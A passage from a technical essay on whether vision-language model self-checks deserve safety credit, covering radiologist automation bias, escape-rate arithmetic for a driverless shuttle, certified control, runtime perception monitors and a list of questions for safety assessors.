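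Other recent methods check the image again instead of comparing texts. *CheXPoT* (2026) uses visual verification to correct finished reports, and *Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification* (2026) looks for evidence against a model's statements. As with missed road users, catching a finding that the report omitted would mean searching the whole image again.

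### The radiologist as the second check

If the self-check can't reliably catch omissions, the radiologist has to catch them. A radiologist who examines the X-ray before opening the draft is fairly independent of the VLM, but one who starts with the draft may look mainly for the findings it lists. In a pilot study described in Harrison.ai's press release, draft reports reduced reporting time by 49%. Much of this reduction could come from less typing, but some could come from spending less time examining the image.

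Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested radiologists for automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. In three of the sessions, they also received results that supposedly came from an AI, some deliberately wrong. When these results wrongly showed nothing of concern, the radiologists missed 33.0% of the abnormal cases, compared with 2.7% when they read the same X-rays without AI. Only four X-rays had this type of error, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is very large.

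Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experienced radiologists too, though less than their less experienced colleagues. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The most experienced group chose the correct category for 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

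None of these experiments tested a "verified" label, but the way the software presented its results mattered. In the chest X-ray study, the radiologists missed 33.0% when they thought the AI's result would stay in the patient's file and 26.7% when they thought it would be deleted. When the AI also drew a box around suspicious areas, they missed 20.7%. A label that makes a draft seem more authoritative would probably increase misses, and a self-check that accepts most errors would put that label on most incomplete drafts.

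Aidoc has acknowledged that automation bias can occur with generated reports, as Hall (2026) reported in *Aidoc's First Read X-Ray Reporting Software Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*. The AI Act's article on human oversight requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not be enough, so a manufacturer that counts the radiologist as a risk control should measure how many errors radiologists catch when using the actual software.

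### A thousand chest X-rays

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 chest X-rays, each with one important finding. The VLM's drafts miss 100 of these findings, and a radiologist working without the drafts would also miss 100. Assume for simplicity that whenever the self-check flags an incomplete draft, the radiologist looks again and finds what is missing.

If all the failures are independent and the self-check also misses 10% of findings, it passes 10 of the 100 incomplete drafts. The radiologist misses the finding on one of those 10 X-rays. Without the self-check, the radiologist would have missed it on 10 of the 100.

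In practice, drafts and radiologists miss some of the same findings. Harrison.ai reports that, in its internal tests on 14 types of finding, its drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, so both missed the other 37%. Since the draft and the radiologist miss equally many findings in this example, the radiologist also misses 37 of the 100 findings that the drafts omit.

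The self-check could also share the VLM's blind spots. For such a dependent check, the table uses an assumed pass rate of 70% for incomplete drafts. This is close to both RadFlag's false-acceptance rate for MedVersa's false sentences and the *Verification Mirage* average, although neither study measured omitted findings in reports. The last row adds a "verified" label, which is assumed to raise the radiologist's miss rate to 60% on drafts that pass the check.

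| | Incomplete drafts that the check passes | Findings the radiologist then misses | Findings missed without the self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check and radiologist both independent | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Dependent check, independent radiologist | 70 | 7 | 10 |
| Check and radiologist both dependent | 70 | 26 | 37 |
| Both dependent, with a "verified" label | 70 | 42 | 37 |

If the failures are dependent, the self-check still prevents 11 missed findings, but 26 remain, compared with one if the failures are fully independent. The actual number may be higher than 26, because findings that both the VLM and its check overlook are probably harder than average for the radiologist too.

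The label would cancel the whole benefit if it raised the miss rate on the drafts that pass from 37% to 37/70, or about 53%. Bernstein and colleagues measured a larger increase when a supposed AI wrongly reported nothing of concern.

The assumption about flagged drafts is also optimistic. If the check flags 10% of the 900 complete drafts, it produces 90 false alarms alongside 30 correct flags. The proportion of false alarms would be even higher in an ordinary day's work, which includes many normal X-rays. Radiologists who learn that most flags are false may recheck flagged drafts less carefully.

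The software could mark doubtful drafts and leave the others unlabeled. That seems safer than a "verified" label, but radiologists may come to treat an unmarked draft as approved. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) found signs of this in *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography*. Readers using software that marked suspicious areas detected fewer cancers than a separate group without it, and the difference was largest for cancers the software had failed to mark correctly.

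## Writing the safety case and choosing a role for self-verification

A manufacturer that wants safety credit for a self-check has to write down what the check contributes and why an assessor should believe it. A safety case splits one claim about the whole system into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes the argument as a chain whose links include the software's specification, the physical behavior of sensors and actuators, and assumptions about the people involved. Mathematical proof can support some links, but experts have to judge others by inspection.

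### From a vague claim to a testable one

An assessor can't test a supplier's claim such as "The VLM verifies its own object list, so missed pedestrians are very unlikely." It gives no driving conditions, rate or reaction, and "verifies" could mean anything from a second prompt to a second sensor.

Suppose the vehicle is a driverless shuttle that runs in city streets at up to 30 km/h. Its perception system, a VLM, omits a pedestrian in the shuttle's path in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. The safety team has decided that no more than 1 encounter in 100,000 may end with the pedestrian still undetected when the shuttle has to brake. (Both figures are invented for the example.) The top claim could then read:

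"By day or under street lighting, at up to 30 km/h, the shuttle will fail in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters to detect a pedestrian in its path in time to stop, provided the pedestrian is visible from 40 meters."

To meet this target, the monitor may accept at most 1% of the lists that omit such a pedestrian. The claim rests on five sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | How a self-check does |
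|---|---|---|
| Detection: the monitor accepts fewer than 1% of incomplete lists | 299 separate omissions with no misses, in each lighting condition, with human labels | The LLaVA check came close, but only by rejecting nearly every list |
| Independence: whatever hides a pedestrian from perception does not also hide them from the monitor | A dependent failure analysis and a count of joint misses | Fails, because the weights, encoder and camera frame are the same |
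| Timing: the verdict arrives while the shuttle can still stop | The slowest verdicts on the shuttle's own computer, and a timer | Possible at this speed |
| Reaction: the shuttle brakes safely after a rejection and rarely brakes for nothing | Braking tests, and false alarms per hour of ordinary driving | Doubtful, given the false-alarm rates so far |
| Change control: the evidence applies to the version on the road | A fixed model, weight format and prompt, and a new test of the complete system after each change | Achievable if the supplier cannot change the model remotely |

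The timing sub-claim leaves little margin even at 30 km/h. With three checks of 0.485 seconds each and a badly timed frame, the shuttle needs 20.5 meters to stop. If each check must also wait for a new object list that takes just as long to write, the distance grows to 36.7 meters, close to the claim's 40-meter limit.

The self-check does not meet the independence requirement. At the false-acceptance rates in the earlier escape-rate example, the list and the check would both miss between 37 and 71 encounters in 100,000, and the target is 1. Those rates are not for missed pedestrians, but the rate for missed pedestrians would have to be far lower than any of them to meet the target.

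The team needs the independence sub-claim to extend the safety claim beyond the scenes it tested. Within those scenes the sub-claim is redundant, because detection measured on lists that really do omit a pedestrian already reflects any blind spots that the list and the check share. But 299 omissions can cover only so many causes, and the shuttle will eventually meet others, such as a crowd in carnival costumes. A monitor that uses a different sensor has a fair chance of catching an omission with a new cause, while a self-check will probably fail along with the list. ASIL decomposition would require the independence argument in any case.

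An assessor should also find out where the 299 omissions came from. The quickest way to produce them is to take correct lists and delete a pedestrian from each. The VLM found those pedestrians when it wrote the lists, so it will probably find them again when it checks. A 99% detection rate on this test would therefore be almost no evidence that the VLM can catch omissions of people it doesn't recognize.

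### Certified control

To repair the argument, the team needs a checker that fails for different reasons than the system it checks. Jackson and colleagues argue that a useful monitor must be simple enough to verify, must not intervene when the car's action is safe, and must prevent collisions in a wide range of typical conditions. They doubt that a monitor with its own perception can meet all three requirements, because telling snowflakes from obstacles, for example, would require software too complicated to verify.

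In their design, certified control, the main controller does the difficult interpretation and gives the monitor evidence that is easy to check:

1. The lidar signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can select readings but can't fake them.
2. The controller proposes an action, such as driving on, and selects readings that show it is safe. It leaves out reflections from snow.
3. The monitor checks that every selected point is at least the stopping distance away, that the points span the lane, and that the gaps between neighboring points are small enough.
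4. If any check fails, the monitor blocks the action.

Each lidar reading is physical evidence that the line from the lidar to the point of reflection is clear. A dense enough set of readings therefore rules out any obstacle that is both taller and wider than the gaps between them.

Requiring a certificate works unusually well for catching omissions. An object list gives no evidence that a pedestrian is absent, whereas a certificate has to contain positive evidence that the space is empty. If the controller overlooks a pedestrian in the lane, its certificate either includes the person's reflections, which are too close, or leaves them out, which creates a gap. The monitor rejects the certificate in both cases.

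The monitor had 32 lines of code and the controller had 2,162, but 2,064 of the controller's lines belonged to two general-purpose libraries, which weakens the comparison. The gap would be much larger with a real perception system, since this controller used no machine learning. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the monitor's code was correct, and used an automated solver to confirm that a valid certificate rules out obstacles above the size limit.

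The team also tried the design on a one-tenth-scale car. The monitor let the car drive through falling confetti that simulated snow, and stopped it when the controller wrongly filtered out plastic cables representing fallen branches. These were demonstrations, so they provide no detection or false-alarm rate.

Certified control has several gaps. The lidar monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size, and it can accept a path that contains a tall but very thin object. A bug in the controller can produce a bad certificate and stop the car on an empty road. The certificate also covers only the current state of the lane, so it doesn't protect a person who is about to step out from between parked vans.

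Finding the lane is a separate problem. *Certified Control* (Chow, Richmond and colleagues), an earlier version of the paper, describes a certificate for lane lines in camera images, but the team had not yet formally verified the lane monitor in 2021. The approach also assumes that the controller can provide evidence for its decisions, which a single network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands may be unable to do.

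### Comparing camera and lidar

*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a function monitor that compares two object lists, one from a camera and one from lidar. It checks only objects within a region around the car, and this region changes with speed and steering angle. Objects in the two lists match if their class, distance, width and height are similar enough. The lists are inconsistent if any object has no match.

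The team tested the monitor on a stationary model car in three scenes. In the first, a wooden dummy stood in a region where only the lidar camera detected it, and the monitor correctly reported an inconsistency. In another, the dummy stood outside that region, and in the last, both sensors detected a traffic light. The monitor correctly reported consistent lists in both cases. These results show that the software works as designed, but three static scenes can't establish a detection rate.

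If both lists are empty, the monitor reports that they are consistent, so it does not flag a pedestrian whom both channels miss. Although the two channels used different sensors, both used the same small detector design, YOLO Nano, and the lidar camera seems to have supplied the distances for both lists. Aslam and colleagues left the car's reaction to an inconsistency for future work.

### FAME and its 93.5%

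The FAME framework in Yang and Wang's *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) turns a formal rule about the perception system's output into a small program that checks it continuously. For any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 meters ahead, their rule requires the detector's confidence to stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

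In the CARLA simulator, a YOLOv4 detector went through 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. It failed the safety requirement in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and FAME caught 29 of those failures (93.5%). In one of those scenarios, a low sun hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and FAME detected that a person it had been tracking had vanished.

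FAME missed two of 31 cases, so the test supports a miss rate below about 19% at 95% confidence. It raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios, but Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6% of scenarios.

In both missed cases, the detector had confidently labeled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applies only to objects the detector classified as pedestrians, so a person it never detects can't violate the rule. The shuttle has this same hazard. Yang and Wang propose another rule, that a true pedestrian must never be labeled "statue". Engineers can apply this rule in a simulator, where the correct labels are available, but a car on the road doesn't have them.

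Yang and Wang also suggest ASIL decomposition, with a hard-to-verify network responsible for an ASIL D function and a FAME monitor at, for example, ASIL B. This pairing doesn't meet the conditions for decomposition, because the network would also have to reach ASIL B and the monitor would have to achieve the safety goal on its own. The monitor can't do that if it relies on the network to find the pedestrian first.

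### Monitoring the image itself

An input monitor checks whether the image resembles the developers' training or test data, without using the object list. Developers can build one with a vision foundation model, a large network trained on a broad range of images. The network converts each frame into a set of numbers, and a statistical model estimates how unusual those numbers are. Developers don't need examples of failures to build this kind of monitor.

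A foundation model used as a monitor can reveal fog, glare or a strange object that fills much of the view. It is less likely to reveal a pedestrian in dark clothes, who may occupy very few pixels in an image of an otherwise ordinary street. It may also share training data, or even an image encoder, with the VLM it monitors.

The next table compares how the designs would handle three versions of the missed-pedestrian hazard. No study has tested the designs side by side, so the entries are inferred from how each one works.

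| | Camera model never detects the person | Camera model detects the person, then loses them | Person steps out from behind a van at close range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified control with lidar | Caught if the person is in the lane | Caught if the person is in the lane | Caught, but perhaps too late to stop |
| Camera and lidar function monitor | Caught if the lidar model detects them | Caught if the lidar model detects them | Caught late, if only one model detects them |
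| FAME with the tested rule | Missed | Usually caught | Missed if the camera model never detects them |
| Input monitor | Missed unless the whole image is unusual | Caught if glare or similar is the cause | Missed |
| VLM self-check | Often missed | Sometimes caught | Often missed, and slow |

For the shuttle, certified control looks like the best of these, because it is the only one that doesn't need any model to recognize the pedestrian.

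### Four roles for the VLM

A team that adds one of these checkers can still use the VLM. The available credit depends on the VLM's role.

| Role | Evidence needed | Safety credit available |
|---|---|---|
| A self-check improves the VLM's own output | Lower miss rate after the check, with few correct detections deleted | None for the check; the improvement counts once, in perception's miss rate |
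| The VLM gives a driver an advisory warning | Detection and false-alarm rates, and tests of how quickly real drivers respond | Little, and only for the warning and the driver together; none without a driver |
| The VLM monitors a different perception system | Its false-acceptance rate on that system's own misses, plus timing and a dependent failure analysis | Possibly a small, measured reduction in stated conditions |
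| A conventional checker carries the ASIL and the VLM adds coverage | Full evidence for the checker, and proof that the VLM can't weaken it | Full credit for the checker, none for the VLM |

The first role is the easiest to justify, but it still needs testing. The self-check in *BetterCheck* deleted hundreds of correct sentences to remove a few wrong ones, and a filter like that could make the shuttle's perception worse.

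Sony's new system has the second role. The company showed it at the China International Import Expo on November 5, 2026. According to IT之家's *索尼全球首发“基于视觉语言模型的驾驶接管危险预警”，为驾驶员提供分级提示* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, a VLM analyzes images of the road ahead and judges whether conditions are near or beyond the limits for which the assisted-driving system was designed. It has three levels of warning:

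- Near the limits, it tells the driver to prepare to take over.
- Beyond the limits but without an emergency, it guides the driver to take over.
- In a high-risk situation, such as a sudden obstacle or a perception failure, it calls for an emergency takeover.

Sony's team trained and validated the model with simulated data that included night driving, heavy rain and high speeds. The team is now testing the system on roads in Suzhou with Tsinghua University's automotive engineering school. A5创业网's *索尼携12项首发首秀亮相2026进博会，与中国共创全新体验与长期价值* (2026), which appears to reprint Sony's announcement, describes the system as a way to help decide when drivers should take over and to help design how the car communicates with them. Neither account gives detection, false-alarm or response-time figures, so an assessor would have no basis yet for giving the system credit.

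The first level of warning seems the most realistic. A driver can prepare for heavy rain over several seconds, but a sudden obstacle leaves little time for a VLM to answer and a person to react. Jackson and colleagues consider even an ordinary handover problematic, because people become less vigilant when they only supervise.

Toyota also plans to make a VLM, its AI Vision Engine, a core part of its next generation of driver-assistance systems. The company claims that the engine can detect potential risks, according to the trade publication WardsAuto. Toyota paid for WardsAuto's travel to the launch.

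In the third role, the VLM checks another perception system's output instead of its own, which removes the most obvious shared cause of failure. The CARLA study is the closest example, though its monitors evaluated a planner's trajectories instead of an object list. The calibrated versions raised alarms on about half of the safe trajectories. For the shuttle, the team would have to collect cases where the other perception system missed a pedestrian and count how many the VLM missed too. If the VLM missed half, it would halve the number of escapes. That would be a real benefit, but it is far short of the hundredfold reduction in the shuttle's safety case and wouldn't justify an ASIL split.

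The fourth role is the most useful for a vehicle that has to meet ASIL D. A conventional checker has to satisfy the whole requirement, and the VLM can only make the shuttle more cautious, for example by slowing it down. This resembles the split of ASIL D into D(D) and QM.

The arrangement fails if engineers also let the VLM cancel braking that it classifies as unnecessary, although this would reduce false alarms. Suppose the conventional checker misses 1% of hazards and the VLM wrongly cancels braking for 10% of the hazards the checker detects. The combined system then misses 1 − 0.99 × 0.90 = 10.9% of hazards, almost eleven times as many as the checker alone. The VLM would also become part of the ASIL D function.

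### The case for some credit

Giving the VLM no credit may be too strict for scenes that no conventional checker can interpret. In Waymo's example of a burning vehicle, the lanes are clear, so a lidar checker would let the car drive past the fire. Traffic lights carried on a truck pose no geometric problem either. Engineers can't write a rule for every scene like these, so an imperfect VLM may be the only check available, and a safety case that ignores it would overstate the remaining risk.

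Researchers have built VLM anomaly detectors for such scenes. One of them, SAVANT, has a VLM describe the street, the infrastructure, the movable objects and the surroundings separately before it judges whether the scene is anomalous. The semantic observer has a similar purpose. Both judge the scene instead of an earlier answer, so they belong to the third kind of monitor in the table of roles. Neither suits the shuttle's hazard well, because a street with a pedestrian in it is not anomalous.

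Under ISO 21448, a measured reduction in risk from self-verification could be part of the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, even where ASIL decomposition is not possible.

A modest claim also needs few test cases. If a VLM catches five out of five hazardous scenes, the team can claim with 95% confidence that it catches more than half. If it misses one, the team needs eight scenes in total to make the same claim. But the scenes have to be a random sample of the unusual scenes that the car will encounter, and those have little in common. Five scenes of burning vehicles provide almost no evidence about floods. The team can therefore make the claim only for types of scene that it has identified and sampled, though much of the VLM's appeal is in handling scenes that nobody foresaw.

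Independence is less of an obstacle when the VLM monitors a conventional system. An object detector with no category for fire can't flag a fire as a danger, and a VLM doesn't have that limitation. The two may still rely on the same dirty camera or dark image. If one VLM both interprets the scene and checks the interpretation, the check is again not independent.

A little credit therefore seems defensible when a VLM monitors a separate system. The team would have to name the type of scene, count how often both systems fail on it, and keep false alarms low enough that reacting to alarms doesn't create more risk than it removes. A claim to halve the risk from burning vehicles might be realistic, but it should have no effect on the ASIL D requirement for pedestrians, which other components would still have to meet in full.

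### Ten questions for an assessor

An assessor could put these questions to a supplier that claims credit for a language-model monitor. Any answer in the right-hand column should be enough to reject the claim as written.

| Question | Answer that fails the claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Which error does the monitor detect, and in which driving conditions? | "It detects hallucinations and other perception errors." |
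| 2. Which other component has a weaker requirement because of this monitor? | "We haven't worked that out." |
| 3. What share of the perception system's own misses does the monitor accept? | "It is 97% accurate across all frames." |
| 4. Where did the test omissions come from, and how many separate encounters do they cover? | "We deleted pedestrians from correct lists," or "We have 10,000 frames from 12 drives." |
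| 5. Who decided which outputs were wrong? | "The same model graded them." |
| 6. What do the monitor and the perception system share? | "Only the model. The check runs in a fresh context." |
| 7. How slow are the slowest verdicts, and what does the vehicle do if none arrives? | "The median is half a second. Without a verdict, it carries on as normal." |
| 8. How many false alarms occur per hour of ordinary driving, and what harm could each one cause? | "We count false alarms as harmless because the vehicle stops." |
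| 9. Can the monitor cancel or delay a reaction by another safety component? | "Yes, it filters out unnecessary braking." |
| 10. Which changes require a new test of the monitor and perception together? | "Only changes to our own code. The supplier updates the model automatically." |
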